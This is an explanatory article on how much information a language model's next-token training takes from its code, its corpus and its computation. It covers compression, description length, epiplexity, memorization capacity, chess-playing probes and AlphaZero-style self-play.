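# Next-token prediction: a short training objective and the complexity held in its training text

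## The training objective, the corpus and the question of what was specified

Next-token prediction is the first training objective for nearly all large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, developers run the model over a very large body of text, the corpus, and adjust it to assign more probability to the piece that actually came next. In later phases, together called post-training, they use examples, preferences and reinforcement learning to shape the model's behavior.

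The pretraining objective fits on one line, but the resulting models can write grammatically, state many facts, translate and program. Nobody wrote these abilities into the training program. One explanation is that the complexity comes from the corpus, which many people wrote. How far that explanation holds depends on what the program, the text and the computation of training each contribute.

### How a text supplies its own answers

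Before a language model processes text, software called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, explains the next step with a chunk of five tokens. The training program makes two lists from the chunk. The inputs leave out the last token and the targets leave out the first, so each input token is paired with the one that follows it. Five tokens therefore give four predictions to train on. Researchers call the method self-supervised because the text supplies the answers and nobody has to label anything by hand. A mask inside the network blocks each position from using later tokens, since otherwise the model could copy the answers.

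The program then scores the model's predictions with a formula called the loss:

L = −(1/N) · Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the token that occurred at position i, p is the probability the model gave it based on the preceding tokens, and N is the number of predictions. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. Most training code uses natural logarithms, which changes only the unit. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.693 in Raschka's worked figures and exactly 1 bit here.

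A tokenizer might split the sentence "Rain fell all night." into five tokens, including the full stop. The four predictions might then go as follows, with invented probabilities.

| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability given to it | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | fell | 1/4 | 2 |
| Rain fell | all | 1/8 | 3 |
| Rain fell all | night | 1/2 | 1 |
| Rain fell all night | . | 1/2 | 1 |

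The sentence takes 7 bits in total, so the loss is 1.75 bits per token. A probability of 1/4 corresponds to 2 bits because two binary digits are just enough to pick out one of four equally likely possibilities, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11. Each further halving of the probability adds one bit, and a token given a probability of 1/100 takes about 6.6 bits.

For each of the model's parameters, or weights, which are its adjustable numbers, the program works out whether raising or lowering it would reduce the loss. It then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that does so, and repeats the process with the next batch of text.

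### Loss as code length

The word "bits" is meant literally. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains how arithmetic coding turns any next-token predictor into a lossless text compressor. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible next tokens, giving each a slice as wide as its probability. It keeps the slice for the token that occurred, divides that slice in the same way for the following token, and continues to the end of the text. For the sentence above (taking the first word as known), the final slice has width 1/4 × 1/8 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/128. Seven binary digits, plus a small overhead, are enough to identify a number inside it. Anyone with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the sentence from that number. Lowering the loss therefore shortens the compressed text, since the same formula measures both.

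Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, proved that a good predictor yields a compressor whose expected output, over a complete text, is at most 2 bits longer than the predictor's total loss. They also proved that an efficient predictor can be built from a compressor that preserves alphabetical order, with a loss no higher than the compressed length. Without that condition, a good compressor may not yield a good predictor. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, on which much of cryptography relies), some efficient compressors reach the best possible length on data that no efficient predictor can predict well.

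The code length covers only the text and assumes that the receiver already has the model. Encoding the model itself would take additional bits, and for large models an enormous number of them.

### Regular strings and random strings

The description length of an object is the number of bits it takes to describe it exactly in some fixed language. If the language is a programming language, a description of a string is any program that prints the string and stops. The Kolmogorov complexity of the string is the length of the shortest such program, however long it takes to run.

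Peter Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates the idea with strings of 10,000 binary digits. One is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a single line of code with a loop can print. Another comes from tosses of a fair coin. With overwhelming probability, the shortest program that prints this second string is about as long as the string itself, because it can do little more than contain the string and print it. There are far fewer short descriptions than long strings, so for any description method fixed in advance, the chance of shortening a coin-toss string by more than 20 bits is below one in a million.

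In another of Grünwald's examples, zeros are about four times as common as ones but otherwise fall at random. Encoding the string with a predictor that assigns probability 4/5 to a zero and 1/5 to a one takes about 0.72 bits per digit, or about 7,200 bits in total. English text also lies between the two extremes. Grünwald points out that most sequences of words are not sentences, so one can save space by first describing a grammar and then using it to describe the text.

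The choice of programming language changes a string's Kolmogorov complexity, though only by a constant that does not grow with the string. A more serious limit is that no program can compute it for every string, so in practice people run a compressor to get an upper bound. Kolmogorov complexity is also a poor guide to how much there is to learn. The coin tosses have the highest complexity of these strings but contain no pattern.

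### One program, three corpora

Suppose someone runs the same training program, with no changes to the code, separately on English prose, records of chess games and random digits. The first run produces a system that continues English sentences, and the second produces one that continues chess games. The third produces one that gives every digit a probability of 1/10 and improves no further, with a loss of about 3.3 bits per digit, because earlier digits carry no information about later ones. A large network that went over the same file of digits many times could memorise it, but that would not help it predict fresh digits.

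Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* describes a single file of 200 lines of Python that trains and runs a small GPT-type model without any outside software library. The script takes its vocabulary from the distinct characters in a file named input.txt, so the corpus can be changed by replacing that file, without editing the code. One line handles the shift by one position, and another computes the loss. As published, the script learns from a list of names and can look back over at most 16 characters, which is too few for a game of chess. A serious run would need larger size settings, but these could be fixed once, large enough for all three corpora. The examples accompanying *minGPT*, another of Karpathy's libraries, use the same model code for ordinary text, addition and a sorting task.

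Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, downloaded 16 million games from the chess site Lichess and trained a network of 50 million parameters to predict the next character in lines such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". He gave it no board and no rules. After training, 99.8% of its moves were legal, and it scored 64% against the chess engine Stockfish at its weakest setting, which is rated roughly 1300. Memorized games do not explain these results, because all 100 of the network's games that Karvonen checked had diverged from the training data by the tenth turn. According to his earlier write-up, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), networks of the same design made no legal moves before training.

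Karvonen made small changes to a general-purpose training program by Karpathy, cutting the vocabulary to 32 characters and making every batch begin at the start of a game. The modified program doesn't contain the rules of chess, and a model he trained on blocks cut at random points still learned to play.

The evidence for the random digits is only indirect. Delétang and colleagues found that none of their compressors made random data smaller, and the language model Llama 2 made it about 3% larger. This confirms the counting argument about the data, but it does not show what a network trained on digits would do, because their language models were trained on text.

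Since the code is the same in all three runs, any difference between the English system and the chess system must come from the corpora. The features that all three systems share may instead come from the design of the network or the amount of computation used in training. The comparison holds both fixed, so it cannot measure the effect of either.

### What became of the specification

Designers used to write rules of grammar for programs that handled language and enter facts by hand into programs that needed knowledge. Even AlphaZero, a chess and Go program that learned its strategy by playing against itself, had the board and the rules built in, as Karvonen notes. The designers of a language model write a loss and a training loop. According to the Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, AI companies found it inefficient to hand-code everything a system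 needed, so they gave it learning algorithms instead. This explains why the companies switched, but not what happened to the content they no longer had to write.

A specification here means a statement of what a system should do, against which its behaviour can be judged right or wrong. Perhaps systems no longer need one and can become capable at tasks that nobody has stated, or perhaps something other than the designers' code provides it. On the second view, the 16 million games serve as a rulebook, although the players were only playing chess. The games are an implicit specification, meaning material that determines what a system does without anyone having written it as an instruction to that system. Chess makes this view tempting because it also has an actual rulebook, which anyone can use to classify 0.2% of the model's moves as mistakes. English prose as a whole has no such rulebook,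 and it is much less clear what would count as a mistake there.

The answer matters for two older arguments. In 2019 Richard Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher, claimed that general methods that scale with computation beat methods that build in human knowledge. He called this the bitter lesson. Language models seem to strongly support that claim, unless training on a corpus counts as building in human knowledge. The other argument, known as the complexity of value, comes from AI safety research. It holds that what humans want has no short description, so a short hand-written goal will miss it. The corpus would change that problem considerably if it supplied a long specification that nobody had to write, but not if it conveyed only skill.

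### The objective and the mechanism

A simple training objective does not imply a simple system, though people make that inference when they call a model "just" a next-token predictor. Astral Codex Ten responds with an analogy from evolution. Natural selection shaped the human brain by its effects on survival and reproduction, but a person adding two numbers is not thinking about reproduction. The analogy shows only that what a process selects for can differ from how the selected thing works inside. Identifying the mechanism in a given model takes measurement.

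The same post mentions one such measurement, in which researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break, an instance of next-token prediction. They found that the model represents the position in the line along helix-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space and compares quantities by rotating those curves, although the loss formula includes nothing about helices or counting.

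Chess allows a more thorough check because the true state of the board is always known. Karvonen trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take the numbers inside the network and guess what stands on each square. On games outside the training data, the probes were right for 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for probes on an untrained network. Information can be present in a network without affecting its output, so Karvonen also tested whether changing it would change the network's moves. He subtracted the pattern that stood for one piece from the network's internal state, left the written record of the game unchanged, and checked whether the next moves were legal on a board without that piece. The share of legal moves rose from about 41% without the alteration to 92% with it. The method was imprecise, and in at least one case it also blurred the network's representation of other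 pieces, but a change of that size is hard to explain unless the network uses something like a board to choose its moves.

The network also estimates how strong the players are. When Karvonen started games from positions reached by 20 random moves, its score against Stockfish fell from about 70% to 17%. Adding a pattern associated with strong players to the network's internal state raised the score to 43%. He tentatively explains that the random moves make the record look like a game between weak players, so the network continues it as one. A probe for playing strength classed 99.4% of such games as weak. Because the loss rewards predicting probable moves rather than good ones, a system can have more skill than its predictions show.

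The objective also doesn't determine which mechanism a network learns. Karvonen trained an 8-layer network and a 16-layer network on the same chess games with the same loss. The board could be read most accurately at layer 6 of the smaller network and layer 12 of the larger one. How such a network computes the board from a list of moves is a separate research question, and Mei's *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* proposes an algorithm. If the training text is random digits, by contrast, a network can minimize the same loss by giving all ten digits equal probability.

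## How many bits sit in the code, the corpus and the weights

Running one training program on three corpora shows that the text accounts for the difference between an English system and a chess system, but it doesn't measure how much information the text supplies. The program, the corpus and the trained weights are all files, so each has a description length in bits. We can therefore ask how much of the information in the weights could have come from the program and how much from the corpus.

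### An upper limit from the inputs

Suppose that training is deterministic, so that the same code, random seed and corpus always produce exactly the same weights. Then one can write a program that prints the weights without storing them. It contains the shortest descriptions of the code, the seed and the corpus, followed by a fixed instruction to unpack all three, run the training and print the result. The shortest program that prints the weights cannot be longer than this one, so

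K(weights) ≤ K(code) + K(seed) + K(corpus) + c

where K is Kolmogorov complexity and the constant c covers the fixed instruction. Placing the three descriptions end to end needs no separators if each one marks its own end, which is the usual convention. The general rule, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give it, is K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c for any deterministic procedure f applied to x.

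Large training runs are often not quite deterministic. Processors working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and tiny differences early in training can grow. Engineers can fix the order, though this slows training somewhat. If they don't, the order is a further input with its own term in the sum. The examples and human preferences that developers add in post-training are also inputs with their own terms.

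The code measured here is Karpathy's *microgpt*, which is about as short as a complete training script gets. The corpus and the weights are from Olmo 3, a family of language models that the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025, because the institute published both. The sizes below are approximate.

| Item | Basis | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Training script | 200 lines of about 50 characters | 10 kilobytes |
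| Random seed | 64 bits | 8 bytes |
| Olmo 3 pretraining text | 6 trillion tokens of about 4 bytes | 24 terabytes |
| Olmo 3 weights, larger model | 32 billion parameters of 2 bytes | 64 gigabytes |

The institute trained Olmo 3 with its own code, which is much longer than Karpathy's script. The software libraries beneath that code are also much longer, and much of that length is there to make training fast. Even 100 megabytes of software would be less than 0.2% of the size of the weight file.

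The corpus is the only input large enough to supply most of the information in a big model's weights. The training script and random seed together hold about 80,000 bits, so if the weights can't be described in less than a gigabyte, nearly all of that gigabyte must come from the text.

The bound is a very loose measure of what the weights contain. A program can also print the weights by storing the file, which gives an upper limit of 64 gigabytes, far below the 24 terabytes of text. A good language model might compress that text to about 2 terabytes, but that is still 30 times the size of the weight file. The corpus term becomes informative only when the corpus is small. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) mentions a model with billions of parameters trained on only a few data points. However large the file is, its weights must have a short description, because a short program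 can repeat the training.

An untrained network's weights are pseudorandom numbers that a generator computes from a seed. For a network of Olmo's size, the weight file takes up 64 gigabytes, and no ordinary compressor would shrink it to near the size of the script. Yet the file's Kolmogorov complexity is at most that of the script plus 64 bits for the seed. The size of a weight file is therefore a poor guide to how much information training added.

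A lower limit would be more useful, but little can be proved about one. Finzi and colleagues cite Gregory Chaitin's theorem that every formal system has a constant L such that no particular string can be proved, within the system, to have complexity greater than L. On typical machines L is no more than a few thousand bits. Nearly all long strings are more complex than that, but nobody can prove it for a particular one. For example, nobody could prove even that the shortest description of Olmo 3's weights is longer than a 200-line script.

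AlphaZero's weights take up megabytes, but a short program containing the rules of the game can produce them if it runs for long enough. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so by that measure the weights contain almost no information. Any measure that counts what a trained network has learned as information must account for the limits of the person or machine doing the computing.

### Describing the model and then the data

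One can count the bits in a model and its data together, to see whether the model shortens the description of the data by more bits than it takes to describe the model. Grünwald explains the simplest method, the two-part code. The sender describes a hypothesis H in L(H) bits, then uses H to describe the data D in L(D|H) bits. The best hypothesis minimizes the sum L(H) + L(D|H).

If the earlier string of 10,000 digits has exactly 8,000 zeros and 2,000 ones, three hypotheses give the following totals in bits.

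| Hypothesis | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros and ones are equally likely | almost 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| One digit in five is a one | 14 | 7,219 | 7,233 |
| The digits are exactly this string | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

Fourteen bits are enough for the middle hypothesis because the number of ones can take 10,001 values, and fourteen bits can distinguish 16,384. The last hypothesis fits the data perfectly, but a two-part code penalises this memorisation by counting the bits in the hypothesis too, so moving the noise there from the data saves no bits.

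Grünwald also points out that the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another, so the result may depend on an arbitrary choice of code. Sending the weight file is a bad way to encode a neural network, though it is the obvious one.

In 2023, Delétang and colleagues used language models as compressors. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, reduced a gigabyte of text from the English Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size. The standard compressor gzip reduced it to 32.3%, and LZMA2 to 23.0%. Chinchilla also compressed pieces of images better than PNG and recorded speech better than FLAC, although it had trained mainly on text. But these figures leave out Chinchilla's weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Together, the weights and the compressed text take up about 140 times as much space as the original gigabyte.

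Much smaller networks did better when their weights were counted. A network with 3.2 million parameters, trained on a 100-megabyte portion of the same text, compressed the text to 17.0% of its original size without counting the weights and 17.7% with them, which still beats LZMA2. How large a model is worth sending depends on how much text it will compress. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly 5.6 terabytes, and its 140 gigabytes of weights are 2.5% of that.

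When its weights are counted, Chinchilla is impractical for compressing one gigabyte, but it could still serve as a compressed description of a corpus as large as its training corpus. The 140-gigabyte figure for the weights also overestimates the model's content, because it counts 16 bits for every weight whether or not training stored anything there.

### Sending the lessons in place of the weights

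Prequential coding avoids sending the weights. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained models and agree on a learning rule. They then repeat a short cycle:

1. Both models assign probabilities to the next piece of data.
2. The sender pays the bits for encoding the piece that actually came next.
3. The receiver decodes it, and both sides update their models on it in exactly the same way.

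At the end the receiver has the whole dataset and also an exact copy of the trained model. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, write the total as

L_preq = Σ −log₂ p_i(d_{i+1})

where p_i is the model after i pieces of data and d_{i+1} is the next piece. On a graph of training loss against data seen, the total is the area under the curve, provided that the program scores every piece before training on it.

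A very simple learner illustrates the arithmetic. It only counts digits, and after n digits, k of them ones, it assigns a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) to the next digit being 1. For a string that begins 00010, it needs the following number of bits for each digit.

| Digits so far | Next digit | Probability given to it | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 0.58 |
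| 00 | 0 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| 000 | 1 | 1/5 | 2.32 |
| 0001 | 0 | 2/3 | 0.58 |

This learner needs 7,226 bits to encode 10,000 digits containing 2,000 ones, whatever order they come in. A predictor that used the right proportion from the start would need 7,219. The learner needs about 7 more bits because it has to learn the proportion from the digits, and by the end its estimate is accurate. The proportion is the only thing to learn here, and the remaining bits encode noise.

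The same subtraction works for a language model. Draw a horizontal line across the loss curve at its final level. The area below the line is what the finished model would have paid for the same text, and the area between the line and the curve is the extra cost of having started out ignorant. In the notation of Finzi and colleagues, with Z_i for the i-th piece of training data and P_M for the final model, the estimate of what the model absorbed is

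|P_preq| ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/P_i(Z_i) − log₂ 1/P_M(Z_i)]

If the data are random digits, the loss never falls and the area is zero. If they are one short phrase repeated forever, the loss falls almost at once and the area is small. The area is large only if the loss keeps falling for a long time, which happens when there is always more to learn.

The usual justification is an identity for Kolmogorov complexity. Up to small terms, the complexity of the model equals the joint complexity of the data and the model, minus the complexity of the data given the model. The two areas stand in for the joint and conditional complexities. Each area is only an upper bound on its term, so subtracting one from the other gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the model's complexity. Finzi and colleagues also note that the identity fails once programs have a time limit. The area above the final loss is a rough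 estimate, and unlike the full prequential code, it does not provide a procedure for reconstructing the model.

A complete description of the data also includes the length of the learning program, because the receiver needs that program, as Elmoznino and colleagues explain. Without this term, someone could build the corpus into the learner, which would then predict everything while adding almost no bits to the total. For a training script like Karpathy's, the term is about 80,000 bits, so text hidden in the code accounts for very little of the compression that a language model of any size achieves.

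### A stricter code for the model

Prequential coding reproduces the exact training text, including its noise, much of which doesn't affect how well the model predicts. Qiu and colleagues devised requential coding, which leaves the noise out. A teacher model trains on the real corpus, and the code describes a second model, the student.

At each step, the student generates a numbered series of candidate texts from its current predictions, using a random number generator whose seed the receiver also has. A selection rule accepts one candidate so that the accepted texts follow the teacher's probabilities. The sender transmits only the candidate's number. The receiver regenerates that candidate without needing the teacher or the corpus, and both copies of the student train on it.

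Each step lengthens the code by roughly the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the student to the teacher. This is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the teacher's texts with the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's own. When the two models agree, the step adds almost nothing, even if the text is very unpredictable, because any sample is acceptable.

Qiu and colleagues tested this on models of 100 million parameters, each trained on 2 billion tokens of text or images. The requential code used one to two orders of magnitude fewer bits per token than the prequential code. The full prequential code was longer than the weight file at 32 bits per parameter, which makes it useless as a measure of the model. The area above the final loss gave a smaller estimate, but it was still well above the requential length. Surprisingly, among models that reached the same loss, the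 larger ones had shorter codes, because they learned the same things from fewer corrections.

The method describes the student exactly, but the student only approximates a model trained in the ordinary way. The encoding time grows exponentially with the divergence, so Qiu and colleagues calculated the code lengths without transmitting anything. The code also never gets shorter, even if the student later forgets something it learned early on, so the true content of a model could be lower still.

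### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

In the string with 2,000 ones, it was obvious which bits were noise. In real data, the line between pattern and noise depends on how much computation is available. For example, an encrypted message looks random to anyone who can't break the cipher. Finzi and colleagues build this dependence into their definitions.

Let X be a whole dataset, treated as a random draw from some source of n-bit strings, and let T be a limit on running time. Consider every program P that can, within that limit, both generate samples and calculate the probability of any given string. Let P* be the program that minimises

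|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and E is the average over draws of X. If two programs tie, the shorter one wins. The two parts of the minimum then have separate names:

S_T(X) = |P*| is the epiplexity of X.

H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)] is its time-bounded entropy.

Epiplexity is the length of the best model that an observer with limited computation could use, and time-bounded entropy is the part of the data that the observer still cannot predict with that model. Together, the definitions describe a two-part code with a time limit.

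For n coin tosses, the best program is one line stating that all strings are equally likely, so the epiplexity is close to zero and the time-bounded entropy is n bits. Memorising a particular file of tosses would not help, because the average is taken over everything the source might have produced. For a simple repeating pattern, both quantities are close to zero.

These definitions differ from Kolmogorov complexity on pseudorandom numbers. A cryptographic generator stretches a seed of k bits into a much longer string of n bits, so the string's Kolmogorov complexity is little more than k. Finzi and colleagues proved that for any observer limited to polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length), the time-bounded entropy of the output is nearly n and its epiplexity stays close to a constant. The weights of an untrained network are similar in practice.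 Someone with unlimited time could reduce gigabytes of these weights to a script and a seed, but anyone else would be unable to distinguish them from noise.

Much less has been proven about how large epiplexity can get. Finzi and colleagues proved that, if one-way functions exist, epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of n for some sources. That would amount to only a few dozen bits for a corpus of terabytes. The case that natural text contains gigabytes of learnable structure therefore rests on measurement.

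To measure it, they restrict the search to neural networks. Training a network of N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and running it over a test set of 𝒟 tokens takes another 2N𝒟. For a fixed total number of operations, they look for the N and D that give the shortest two-part code, using either the prequential or the requential estimate of the model's length. This can only approximate the definition, since some program other than a neural network might do better.

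### One trillion tokens of text

Nobody needs to retrain a large model to get a rough figure for a large corpus, because developers have published formulas for how loss falls with scale. The standard form is

Loss = E + (N₀/N)^α + (D₀/D)^β

Here E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data (not the average in the previous formulas), and the other constants come from fitting the formula to many training runs. For a model of unlimited size, the term with N disappears. After u tokens the loss is then E + (D₀/u)^β, and the area above its final level after D tokens is

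∫ [(D₀/u)^β − (D₀/D)^β] du = β/(1−β) · D₀^β · D^(1−β)

with u running from 0 to D. Finzi and colleagues show that this is also the epiplexity estimate for a dataset of D tokens when computation is unlimited, because the best training set then turns out to be as large as the dataset itself. The unpredictable remainder is D·E + D₀^β · D^(1−β).

The best-known constants come from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), who trained Chinchilla and reported E = 1.69, D₀^β = 410.7 and β = 0.28. For D = 10¹² tokens, D^0.72 is about 4.37 × 10⁸ and β/(1−β) is about 0.389. Multiplying these two values by D₀^β gives about 7.0 × 10¹⁰ nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. One nat is 1.44 bits, so this is about 10¹¹ bits, or 12.6 gigabytes.

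The result depends on the constants in the fit. Finzi and colleagues use a less rounded version of the same fit, with β = 0.285. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to data points they recovered from a graph in the original paper, because the published constants did not match those points well.

| Constants | E | D₀^β | β | Absorbed | Unpredictable |
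|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 12.6 GB | 337 GB |
| Finzi and colleagues | 1.69 | about 411 | 0.285 | 11.2 GB | 333 GB |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 2,085 | 0.366 | 8.8 GB | 343 GB |

A change in the third decimal place of β moves the estimate by more than a gigabyte, so only its order of magnitude is fairly reliable. Under any of these fits, a trillion tokens, or about 4 terabytes of plain text, compress to about 350 gigabytes. Of that, 2.5% to 3.6% is structure that the model learned. The rest records particular choices that even a very good model can't fully predict, such as which name a novelist picked or which of two synonyms came next.

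The formula fails for the first few tokens, where it gives losses far worse than blind guessing, but those tokens contribute well under a thousandth of the total. The more serious problems are that the calculation assumes a model of unlimited size and uses a prequential estimate, the area between the loss curve and the final loss. According to Finzi and colleagues, this estimate is typically several times larger than the requential one, though the two tend to rank datasets similarly. If the same ratio holds at this scale, which nobody has tested, the requential estimate for a trillion tokens would be a few gigabytes.

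Because the exponent 1−β is below 1, each further trillion tokens adds less information than the one before. Doubling the corpus multiplies the absorbed information by about 1.65 with Hoffmann's constants and by about 1.55 with Besiroglu's. *There Are Fewer Facts Than Words* (Dębowski, 2022) gives a mathematical model of why the growth slows but does not stop. In the model, a text consists of statements of the form "fact number k is true" or "fact number k is false". The statements never contradict each other, and low-numbered facts come up far more often than high-numbered ones. A reader soon knows the common facts, but rarer ones keep appearing. The number of facts covered without a gap, counting up from the first, grows as a power of the text's length with an exponent below 1.

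In this model the facts are as independent as coin tosses, so a reader can't deduce them and has to read about them. Real corpora presumably contain both such facts and regularities that a clever enough reader could work out. Dębowski's theorem shows only that, in a wide class of texts, the number of independent facts grows no faster than the number of distinct words. He leaves open whether it grows nearly that fast in natural language.

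### Text, chess and images compared

The trillion-token figure is an extrapolation, but Finzi and colleagues also measured epiplexity directly, using the stricter requential method, on web pages from OpenWebText, chess games from Lichess and small images from CIFAR-5M. The size of each dataset is given as 5 billion tokens in the paper's main text and appendix, but as 1 billion in the results caption. The networks had between 1 million and 160 million parameters, and computation was limited to 6 × 10¹⁸ operations.

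For the web pages and chess games, each token was a single character. The 32-by-32-pixel pictures were converted to greyscale and fed in row by row as 1,024 brightness values. The web pages, from OpenWebText, had the highest epiplexity, followed by the chess games and then the pictures. In all three, epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information. The pictures held the most information overall, but more than 99% of it was random to these networks, mostly the exact brightness of individual pixels.

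Qiu and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the first, used the same coding method on datasets of 5 billion tokens and found a consistent order. Text scored above images, and both scored far above random strings and simple repetitions. Quantities that depend on the weight file or the raw prequential code could not separate these kinds of data. The raw code gave similar values for text, images and random strings.

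These rankings compare datasets per token, but a token can be a character of English or the brightness of one pixel, which are hardly equivalent. With the constants that Finzi and colleagues list, the formula for unlimited model size gives about 0.6 gigabytes for a trillion tokens of raw 32-pixel images. It gives about 1.7 gigabytes if a separate network first replaces the pixels with codes for larger visual features. Language is well above both, at 11.2 gigabytes. The gap between language and images is probably real for models of this type, but its size depends on how the images are divided into tokens.

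Epiplexity also doesn't measure whether the structure is useful. Finzi and colleagues stress that a model may learn a great deal from its data but nothing relevant to a particular task. A corpus of invented languages with elaborate grammars could score highly. They offer the ranking as part of the explanation for why training on text has produced more broadly capable systems than training on images, but three datasets aren't enough to establish the link.

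### How much a parameter can hold

All these estimates concern what a model takes from its data. In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured the most a network can hold. They trained GPT-type networks on uniformly random strings, which contain nothing to generalise from, so the networks could only get better at predicting the strings by memorising them. They counted how many bits each trained network saved in encoding its training strings.

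This design gets around the lack of a lower limit. Anyone who has the weights and the leftover code can reconstruct the strings, so

K(strings) ≤ K(weights) + (bits left over) + c

and therefore K(weights) is at least K(strings) minus the bits left over, minus a constant. For ordinary text this is no help, because nobody knows the Kolmogorov complexity of the text. For coin tosses it is almost certainly close to their full length, by the counting argument. The bits saved are then a lower limit on the content of the weights, with overwhelming probability although without proof.

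Networks trained on random data memorised more as the dataset grew, until the amount levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised this limit only from about 3.5 to 3.8, so most of the extra bits held no memorised data. Networks trained on real text memorised individual passages until they approached capacity. With still more text, they memorised less of each passage and predicted new text better.

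Capacity and epiplexity are different quantities. A network full of memorised coin tosses holds as many bits as it can, all of them from the corpus, but the epiplexity of coin tosses is close to zero. Capacity still limits how much structure the weights can contain, so it can be used to check the trillion-token estimate. By the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a trillion tokens call for a model of 50 billion parameters.

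| Measure for 50 billion parameters | Bits per parameter | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weight file at 16-bit precision | 16 | 100 GB |
| Storage capacity (Morris and colleagues) | about 3.6 | 22.5 GB |
| Area above the final loss, one trillion tokens | 1.4 to 2.0 | 8.8 to 12.6 GB |
| Requential code (Qiu and colleagues) | about 1 | about 6 GB |

The last row is an extrapolation from much smaller models. Qiu and colleagues found that bits per parameter fell as models grew, so the true figure at this size may be lower. Even 1 gigabyte would be 100,000 times the length of the training script.

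For Olmo 3, by contrast, the estimate is more than the weights can hold. The formula for unlimited model size gives 27 to 46 gigabytes for its 6 trillion tokens, but 32 billion parameters at 3.6 bits each can hold only about 14 gigabytes. Part of the excess probably arises because prequential estimates tend to run high. The rest would be structure that a larger model could have learned from the same text but a model of this size could not.

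## What computation and the learner's design add to the data

Two game-playing programs from DeepMind reached superhuman strength without learning from any human games. This casts doubt on the assumption that whatever didn't come from a model's code came from its data. The same assumption underlies the argument that nearly all the content of a language model's weights comes from its corpus, since a training script is too short to hold gigabytes.

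### Go and chess without human games

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international Go titles, by four games to one. According to Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, versions before AlphaGo Zero first trained on thousands of games by human amateurs and professionals. AlphaGo Zero started from random weights instead. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that takes the recent positions on the board and gives two outputs, a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Training repeats a loop:

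1. In each position, the program simulates 1,600 continuations, using the network's outputs to choose which moves to explore.
2. It chooses its move according to how often the search visited each one. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
3. It adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to those of the search, and its estimate comes closer to the actual result.

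The formula that the program minimises is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (1 or −1), v is the network's estimate of it, π(a) is the search's probability for move a, and p(a) is the network's. The last term keeps the weights θ small. The middle term is close to the loss for next-token prediction, with moves in place of tokens, but its targets come from the program's own search instead of a human record. Because the search looks ahead, it usually finds better moves than the network proposes, which gives the network stronger play to imitate. As the network improves, so does the next search.

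The table gives the results of the main matches, each of 100 games. The chess and shogi results come from *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), which introduced AlphaZero, a more general version of the same method.

| Match | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (3 days of training) against the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | 100 | 0 | 0 |
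| AlphaGo Zero (40 days, larger network) against AlphaGo Master | 89 | 0 | 11 |
| AlphaZero against Stockfish, at chess | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| AlphaZero against Elmo, at shogi (Japanese chess) | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| AlphaZero against AlphaGo Zero (3 days), at Go | 60 | 0 | 40 |

AlphaGo Master, which had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online, used the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero but began with human games. Its defeat by AlphaGo Zero doesn't isolate the effect of those games, because Master also used hand-designed features of the position. For a cleaner comparison, the researchers trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture to predict human experts' moves. This network predicted those moves more accurately than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero and played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

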